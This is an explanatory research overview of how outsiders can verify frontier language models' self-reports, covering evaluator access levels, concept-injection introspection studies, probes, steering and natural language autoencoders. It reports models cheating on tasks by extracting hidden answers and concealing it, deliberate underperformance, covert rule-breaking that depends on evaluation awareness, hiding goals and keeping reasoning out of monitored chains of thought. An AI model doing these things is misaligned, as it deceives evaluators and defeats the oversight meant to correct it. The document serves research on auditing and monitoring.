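# Verifying Frontier Models' Self-Reports Without Access to the Weights

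## What is a model's self-report, and what would an outsider need to check it?

A self-report is a language model's statement about its own knowledge, actions, situation, aims or internal states. Anyone who uses a chatbot can get one by asking. Researchers also collect self-reports because they take little effort to collect and, if true, provide information that is hard to get any other way. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites studies in which models state their confidence as a number or fill in emotion questionnaires, and welfare assessments in which Anthropic has its models rate their own sentiment.

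A checker cannot tell a false self-report from a true one by reading it, so they need other information about the model. For the strongest models, the companies that built them hold most of that information.

### How a model processes a text

A language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer sets through training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

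The program splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then runs the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, it does arithmetic on the lists with that layer's weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers it computes along the way are the activations. At the end, it scores every possible next token, picks one based on the scores, adds it to the text, and starts again. Current models often write out a long stretch of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, also one token at a time.

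The weights are part of the model, while each set of activations comes from processing one particular text and is lost unless someone stores it. People usually keep a log of the input text, the output text, and any actions the model took through its tools, such as running code. If a model registered something without writing it down or acting on it, the log will not contain it, but the activations might.

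### Five kinds of self-report

A self-report can be right by accident. For example, a model that says it is bad at long multiplication may be repeating claims about language models in general from its training text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore reserves "introspection" for cases where the model's internal state causes the content of the report. Researchers are still testing whether models ever do this. The causal link matters to an outsider checking the report because, without it, the report would have been the same even if the internal state had been different, so it is not evidence about that state.

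How a checker could confirm a self-report depends on what it is about.

| The report concerns | Example | Could a log confirm it? | Could an internal state confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | "I don't know how to do that" | No, though one correct answer refutes it | Partly, if a tool can find the knowledge inside the model |
| What it did | "I ran all the tests" | Yes, if the log is complete | Rarely needed |
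| What it takes its situation to be | "I thought this was a real user" | No, though written reasoning can refute it | In principle, from the activations at that moment |
| What it aims at | "I only want to help" | No, though conduct can count against it | Only in part, since an aim shows itself over many situations |
| What it feels | "I am content" | No | No: a state may go with the word and still not be felt |

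A model's reports about its actions are relatively easy to check. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also noted that the model had a propensity to conceal misbehavior. METR did this without reading the model's activations, because cheating leaves traces in submitted files and commands. However, a record of commands cannot verify the reason a model gives for an action.

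Models' reports about their own knowledge have some empirical support. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could distinguish questions they were likely to get right from those they were not. But a model's claim not to know something is hard to check from outside, because a model that holds back gives the same wrong answer as one that doesn't know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to underperform, it could do so undetected.

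Training may change what a model says about its aims without changing the aims themselves. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that safety training can suppress the expression of an unwanted goal while the model still represents the goal internally.

Reports of feelings are the weakest kind of self-report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount them. Models learn from human text, which is full of such descriptions. A model also in effect plays a character, so the same weights can produce one character that claims to be conscious and another that denies it. Martorell and Bianchi tried to check such reports against the internal activations of eight models of modest size. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a given property from activations, for states such as happy versus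 sad. Then they compared the probe's reading with the number a model gave when they asked how happy it was. Where they found a reliable link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings if they read it before the question, and 13.6% if they read it after. Asking the question shifted the reading by a median of about three standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as far.

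### A model that says it noticed nothing

In a recurring example, an evaluator puts a model through a safety scenario, such as staged office work in which the model has a chance to break a rule unobserved. The model behaves well. The evaluator then asks whether it thought the scenario was a test, and the model says no.

If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior may be weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use. In an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which it suspected an evaluation, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

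Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it is "unverbalized" when the model never mentions it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) explain why asking a model afterwards does not settle whether it recognized the test. The question itself introduces the idea of a test, and the model's reply concerns a text that now includes the question. The evaluator wanted to know what happened earlier, while the model was working through the scenario.

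What a model says about being tested when asked can differ from what it mentions unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, for two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only read transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, when its answers suggested it was more aware. Even those answers would not establish what the model had recognized in any single scenario.

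The log can disprove the denial but can't confirm it. If the chain of thought contains a line like "this looks like an evaluation", the denial is false. If there is no such line, the model may have noticed nothing, or it may have noticed and not written it down. The absence of such a line is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

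That leaves the activations from the scenario itself, which someone would have to record before anyone asked the question. An activation-based check compares what the model says with what a tool reads from those activations. Such tools make mistakes, but an outsider without the activations cannot run the check at all.

### What outside evaluators can see

Black-box access lets an outsider only send prompts and read outputs. White-box access lets them read or alter the model's internals, meaning its activations, weights, or gradients. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly.

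*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for white-box audits. Its central argument is that finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave proves a failure exists, but failing to find one proves very little. There are too many possible prompts to try, and evaluators' habits decide which ones they try, so they miss failures with unusual triggers. The paper adds that when people ask models to explain their decisions, the explanations tend not to match the actual reasoning, which makes self-reports a poor way to find what prompting misses.

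Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor can collect conversations and look for signs of this. With access, the auditor can test whether any classifier can recover a user's politics from the model's activations. If none can, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adjust its answers, which is much stronger evidence than many conversations that show no flattery. This test assumes a good classifier, and Casper and colleagues concede that interpretability methods are imperfect. For the opposing view, they quote Google, which told EU legislators in 2021 that input-output testing would always beat direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

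Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned the general argument into a three-level scale, partly to specify the "appropriate" access called for in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator has black-box access and can also read the chain of thought, try versions of the model from different stages of training or without safety training, and switch off the filters around it. In the running example, this is enough to repeat the scenario, reword the question and search the reasoning for mentions of a test.

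Access Level 2 adds the probabilities the model assigns to each token it outputs, control over how it picks tokens, and fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data). The evaluator could see whether the "no" was nearly certain or about as likely as another answer, and could try to train a copy of the model to answer more candidly.

Evaluators get full access to activations and gradients only at Access Level 3, along with complete internal test reports. They could then compare the model's denial with its activations during the scenario. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is a little blurred because grey-box access, the usual name for intermediate access, can include some activations, but Charnock and colleagues do not list any at Level 2.

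In practice, evaluators mostly get Level 1 access or less. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, and that evaluators often had only days, while the paper's own scale calls for at least 20 working days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the same month, found that evaluators rarely if ever received even the chain of thought. Access to the chain of thought has since improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in those months for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, though any of the companies could have dropped out without the public knowing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire, but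 the list doesn't include activations. METR wrote afterwards that if future models appear better behaved, a traditional pre-release evaluation won't be able to show whether they have only learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

Outsiders get even basic access only if the developer chooses to give it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although similar American organizations could.

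### Why developers hold back

The most serious worry is theft. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study from the British defense think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. They rated the theft risk from reading a model's internals as high, and the risk from ordinary querying as medium, since a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers. But the high rating covers weights and activations together, and the danger they describe is theft of the weights. In their best-known example, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who receives activations through a controlled interface never holds a file of the weights. However, Charnock and colleagues warn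 that an evaluator with activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model. How far technical protection can prevent this is a separate question.

Developers also worry about losing trade secrets other than the weights. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The proposed safeguards come mostly from other industries. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality clauses and independence rules, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. An AI company could host evaluators in a secure room on its premises, or let them run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. Neither option is ready to use. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface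 that is flexible, comprehensive and secure is an open research problem, and they doubt that, without outside legal backing, companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as firmly as they hold employees.

The objection about staff time gets less attention and has the weakest answer. Someone has to build the interface, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a release, when the company can least spare people. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, to shorten negotiations, and a single liaison for each evaluation. These would reduce the work but not eliminate it. The level they call clearly within reach today is Level 2, which does not include access to the activations.

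An outsider who cannot get open access has three substitutes. Behavioral tests use only the model's visible outputs and try to detect a false self-report by comparing it with the model's behavior elsewhere. In a laboratory-run check, the developer compares the self-report with its model's activations, and outsiders audit the method and the results. Outsiders can also have their own test run on the model inside a secure enclave, with only the result released. A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot access.

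## Can language models report what is happening inside them?

To test whether an internal state causes a self-report, a researcher has to know what the state was and see whether the report changes with it. Conversation alone can't establish that causal link, since a model can imitate human descriptions of thoughts. Researchers therefore put a known state into the model and ask about it.

### Concept injection

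Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, applied this method, concept injection, to Anthropic's Claude models. It has four steps.

1. Build a vector for a concept. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before the reply begins. The researcher repeats this for many other words and subtracts their average from the activations for bread. The remainder is a list of numbers that stands roughly for what is specific to bread.
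2. Add the vector to the model's activations while it processes a different text. If *h* is the list of activations at the chosen layer, *v* the concept vector and α a strength that the researcher picks, the model continues its computation with *h* + α*v* in place of *h*. This is a form of steering, which means adding a chosen vector to strengthen or weaken a concept.
3. Ask. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
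4. Repeat the question with nothing added. These control trials show how often the model claims an injection that never happened.

Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words and had another model grade the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a steered model tends to start writing about the concept anyway, and once it has written "bread" it can infer the injection from its own output.

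Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best, a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models produced no reports of an injection in 100 control trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what an evaluator would ask. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added a vector representing the word to the activations from before it appeared, Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. The self-report did depend on an earlier internal state, as a checker would hope, but it was false because Lindsey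 had planted that state.

The invented reason suggests that the model may also make up details in successful trials. Opus 4.1 sometimes described an injected thought as "overly intense". The experiment can confirm that the model noticed an injection and named the concept, but it can't confirm a description like that.

### What a "yes" is evidence of

An injection might disturb the model and make it more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used harder control questions, which closely resembled the original one, on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). With a strong injection at one layer,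 Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it said "yes" to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. But at some layers, the question about its own state drew more "yes" answers than any of the controls, so a bias toward "yes" does not fully explain the results.

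In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what such a "yes" would show even without the bias. One requirement is privileged access, which means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Without privileged access, an outsider could predict the answer from the text.

Singh and colleagues found that an earlier kind of experiment fails this test. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, and the model could learn from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words alone, and it predicted the groups at least as well as the model did. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning no longer indicated its group, the model's accuracy fell to near chance.

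Concept injection meets the requirement by design, since the text is the same whether or not the researcher adds a vector. But it doesn't show whether the model detects changes to its activations specifically or anomalies in general, because "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials.

To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. The prompt opened by telling the model that it was obsessed with some word and had to mention it in every reply. A model that detects changes to its activations should not report an injection in these trials. Gemma-3-27B reported one in 48.5% of them, although it reported only 10.9% of the real injections and had no false alarms in the ordinary control trials.

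The choice of answers may partly explain this result. A model that can only answer "injected thought" or "nothing" could fairly choose "injected thought" for a prompt that plants an obsession. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the model could also answer "prompt manipulation". With one of their two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | Model said "nothing" | Model said "injection" | Model said "prompt manipulation" |
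|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Added a concept vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

These answers carry some information, since the model said "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. But it labeled real injections as prompt manipulation almost as often as it labeled them correctly. With the other wording, it performed near chance.

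Singh and colleagues conclude that the original design can't demonstrate introspection, not that models lack it. They also hold that passing their own test wouldn't be enough to demonstrate it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it exceeds a threshold would also be accurate, but nobody would credit it with self-knowledge.

An outsider checking a self-report can mostly set that last point aside, because a simple but reliable threshold would still be useful evidence. The practical problem is that different causes can produce the same report. If the model in the staged office scenario says afterwards that something seemed off, an oddly worded document could have prompted that answer as easily as recognition of the test.

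Evidence from inside a model is consistent with this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B arrives at its answer in terms of features, the patterns of activity that an interpretability tool separates out. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to a push in a particular direction. Together they suppress a smaller set of features in later layers, called gates, that promote the answer "No". If they suppress the gates enough, the model says "Yes".

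Macar and colleagues confirmed the role of the gates by changing them directly. When they reset the top gates to their values from ordinary trials, detection of real injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injected trials into ordinary ones, the model claimed an injection in up to 25.1% of trials that had none. Removing the features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. The model's report therefore depends on its internal state, through steps that researchers can trace. But those steps amount to an anomaly detector, as Macar and colleagues also describe them.

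### Noticing without naming

Models detect injected concepts much more often than they can name them. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but its rate of naming the concept correctly never exceeded 13.9%. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

The wrong guesses show that the models had little information about the injected concept. A model with partial access to the concept should produce near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

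The timing suggests that the correct answers come from a different process. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Its correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, by which time continued steering could have pulled the text toward the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept dropped sharply for injections in the middle and later layers. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened and then make up an explanation. They still tentatively conclude that open models seem able to introspect.

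In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more information than this about which concept was injected. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking about the concept. The model then had to pick the concept by number from a shuffled list of nine, so steering could not simply push it to say the word. Reading the model's preferred answer from a layer near the end, they recovered "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never recovered "cats" or "bread". Overall, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

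That figure comes from the best of 24 prompt combinations, and from an intermediate layer rather than the model's reply. Lederman and Mahowald object that a result from an intermediate layer shows only that traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

This gap matters more to evaluators than the philosophical question does. An evaluator who asks "Did you think this was a test?" is asking about the content of an internal state, which the models report worst.

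### Why a "no" is weak evidence

In the running example, the model denies having noticed the test. Concept injection gives a rough idea of how weak a denial can be as evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a concept was injected, and the model detects 20% of injections with no false alarms. A "yes" then proves there was an injection, but a "no" only lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%, because the model says "no" to four out of five injections.

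Smaller models do even worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, in over 78,000 measurements. Ferrara altered a model's internal computation, for instance by setting some activations to zero, and asked whether anything had changed. For comparison, Ferrara also ran sham trials with no alteration. None of the models did better than chance.

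The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two models with about 7 billion weights each. Ferrara reported an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In earlier runs on the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" every time in both conditions, while Mistral-7B claimed a change in nearly every readable reply.

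The information was nevertheless inside the models. Probes that Ferrara trained on the same two models' activations told altered trials from sham trials with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes on later layers, closer to the output, made no errors on 48 test cases. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence also reflected some of this information. The model always said that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one. This was the largest such effect among the eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for having looked at all of them, so it needs replication.

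The chance-level result may not hold for every model. Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to any concept, and Lindsey found that even Claude Opus 4.1 detected such changes, made with random vectors, in only 9 of 100 trials, at a much higher strength. Ferrara also required answers in a rigid format. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma-3-27B, though not in the larger Qwen3-235B.

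The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's self-report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought. Without any explanation in the prompt, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a language model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. When they read the probability of "yes" from intermediate layers, it came close to 100% shortly before the end of the network, then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

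However, an evaluator can't assume that document is the right prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text worked best, with 84% accuracy. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The study had no trials that manipulated only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the improved detection is specific to injections.

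The habit of saying "no" seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues compared published snapshots of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, from successive stages of training to find out when this changes. False alarms fell to nearly zero after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model also began to distinguish injected trials from ordinary ones at this stage.

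Post-training also hides some of what the model could report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse. If so, a developer can change how often its model reports noticing something without changing what the model registers.

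### Does training create self-knowledge or a narrow detector?

Since the information is often present, developers can try training models to report it, and this works very well on the narrow task. Macar and colleagues trained a single fixed vector that they added to Gemma-3-27B's activations at all times. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect steering and reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts. Ferrara fine-tuned one of the 7-billion-weight models that had performed at chance, and it then classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly.

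Researchers disagree about what such training does. Macar and colleagues think their vector mainly amplifies an ability the model already has. The vector is a small change, and detection still worked best at much the same layers. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their experiments because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task.

Testing whether the skill transfers to different kinds of internal events would help settle this. Ferrara's fine-tuned model was tested on new vectors, but the layer, the three positions in the text and the type of alteration were the same as in training. Its perfect score shows that the test can register a signal when a model reports one, but gives no reason to think that the model would also report suspecting that it is being tested.

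The best evidence of transfer comes from a study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose among options such as apartments or vacations, using randomly generated weights for features like price. The training data included example choices but not the weights. When the models were asked how much each feature mattered, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 in new domains. It also raised the correlations for preferences the models had before any of this training, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

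That is a broader ability than detecting one kind of tampering. Still, the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieves without observing its own decision process. These reports also concern stable preferences, so an outsider could check them by watching many choices, but couldn't check a report of a passing suspicion during one scenario that way.

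OpenAI has tried to train a model to be candid about its behavior, rather than to have better access to its internal states. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession on request after its main answer, listing where it had failed to follow its instructions or policies. The confession was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the answer's reward, so the model could not raise that reward by hiding the answer's flaws. The model often confessed to misbehavior that its main answer had left out, though training improved its honesty only modestly.

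Confession training is best suited to reports about actions, because both the model and the grader can check the transcript. If the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down, the grader has nothing to compare a confession with and may reward whatever sounds honest.

Training models to report on themselves can also have side effects. Rivera and Africa's fine-tuning made models worse at refusing harmful requests. Macar and colleagues warn that methods for strengthening introspection could make self-reports more convincing but no more faithful. They recommend against treating such reports as authoritative where safety is at stake.

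### What carries over to closed models

Outsiders can't run concept injection on a closed model because it requires changing the activations. Singh and colleagues therefore could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude and used open-weight models instead. This means the 20% figure for Claude comes only from its developer, and it describes models from 2025.

Results from open models are a poor guide to how the strongest closed models would perform. Ferrara notes that findings from models with at most 15 billion weights can suggest hypotheses about frontier systems but are not measurements of what those systems report. Greater size may help, and the most capable models in Lindsey's study did perform best, but among the other Claude models performance did not closely follow capability. Lindsey also tested variants of the same base models that were post-trained to minimize refusals. Some of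 these had high false-alarm rates, so a developer that changes its post-training would have to repeat the measurements.

An outsider with only black-box access can measure how often a closed model reports an injected thought when there is none, but not how often it misses a real one. The more injections the model misses, the less informative its denials are. Access to token probabilities would add little if the model resembles Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which the signal was strong in the intermediate layers but nearly absent from the output without the right prompt.

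To measure the miss rate for suspicions of being tested, the developer could build a vector for "this is a test", inject it during ordinary conversations, and count how often the model reports suspecting a test. Outsiders could ask for that rate before giving any weight to a denial. The rate would still describe artificial states, which models never encounter in training, and Macar and colleagues caution that the mechanism behind injection reports may not extend to other kinds of introspection.

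## How can activations be used to check what a model says, and how often do such checks err?

Activations can hold information that a model's answers leave out, as Ferrara's probes showed. Three tools can help a checker find it. A probe gives a yes-or-no answer about the activations, steering tests whether a concept affects what the model does, and a natural language autoencoder describes the activations in words.

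### Linear probes

A linear probe turns the activations at one layer and one token into a score between 0 and 1. If *h* is the list of activations, the score is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

*w* is a list of learned numbers, one for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1.

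A researcher needs labeled examples to find *w* and *b*. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes to separate tests from ordinary use, using 1,076 questions from standard benchmarks and the same number of opening messages from people to a chatbot. Devbunova ran them all through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and fitted *w* and *b* so that the scores separated the two groups, without changing the language model.

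Far fewer examples can be enough to train a probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a user's request and once as a test. The prompts in a pair matched in style, length and topic, which makes it less likely that the probe learned to detect something other than the framing.

A probe outputs a score, so the researcher must choose a threshold above which an example is flagged as having the property. A common method is to start from an acceptable rate of false alarms. If that rate is 1%, the researcher runs the probe on examples that lack the property and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. A lower threshold would catch more real cases but cause more false alarms.

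Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on almost the same problem an outsider faces. They used two models that researchers had trained for such experiments. Both models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so nobody could have found the lie by reading them. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, and at a preset threshold it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

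That probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and it read many tokens and six layers at once. Its training set of 163,016 transcripts consisted mainly of statements that contradicted something earlier in the same text. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in a hidden-goal setting where theirs worked. A probe may therefore fail only because it or its training data was inadequate.

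### Steering as a test of what drives behavior

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a test, but the model might never use that information. To help settle this, a researcher can use steering to suppress the concept and measure whether the model's behavior changes.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a common way to build the vector *v*. The researcher writes pairs of texts that differ in the concept and averages the differences between their activations at one layer. Concept injection adds such a vector to the activations *h*. To suppress the concept, the researcher subtracts it, so *h* becomes *h* − α*v*.

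An evaluator would run the staged office scenario many times unchanged and many times with a "this is a test" vector subtracted from the model's activations. If the model breaks the rule more often with the vector subtracted, then recognizing the test was probably part of why it behaved well, and its claim to have noticed nothing is doubtful. The evaluator would also need runs with a random vector of the same size subtracted, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model's behavior.

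A result in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. The model may not have recognized the test, or it may have recognized it and behaved well for other reasons. The vector may also not have captured how the model represents tests in this scenario. Barez and colleagues report that vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

Steering has worked in a case where researchers knew the right answer. In an experiment cited by Devbunova, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during evaluations, then found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed that behavior.

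### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike probes and steering, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require the checker to choose a concept in advance. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with one activation inserted in place of a word, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If the verbalizer turns activation *h* into text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* into AR(*z*), then training minimizes the reconstruction loss

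*L* = E[ ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² ].

That is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations and descriptions. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ],

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions failed to capture between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations. The score doesn't show what was in the missing part.

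In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets. The verbalizer learns to convert activations into such summaries, and the reconstructor learns to convert them back, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text even as the FVE rose, because the loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable. But the first stage also introduces biases, because the verbalizer starts from another model's guesses. Opus 4.5 is prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in the text.

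The verbalizer could in principle learn a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the usable information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLA descriptions for steering. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at that token, the model gave odd numbers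 more often than when they added a random vector. This suggests that the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the model's behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the result appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

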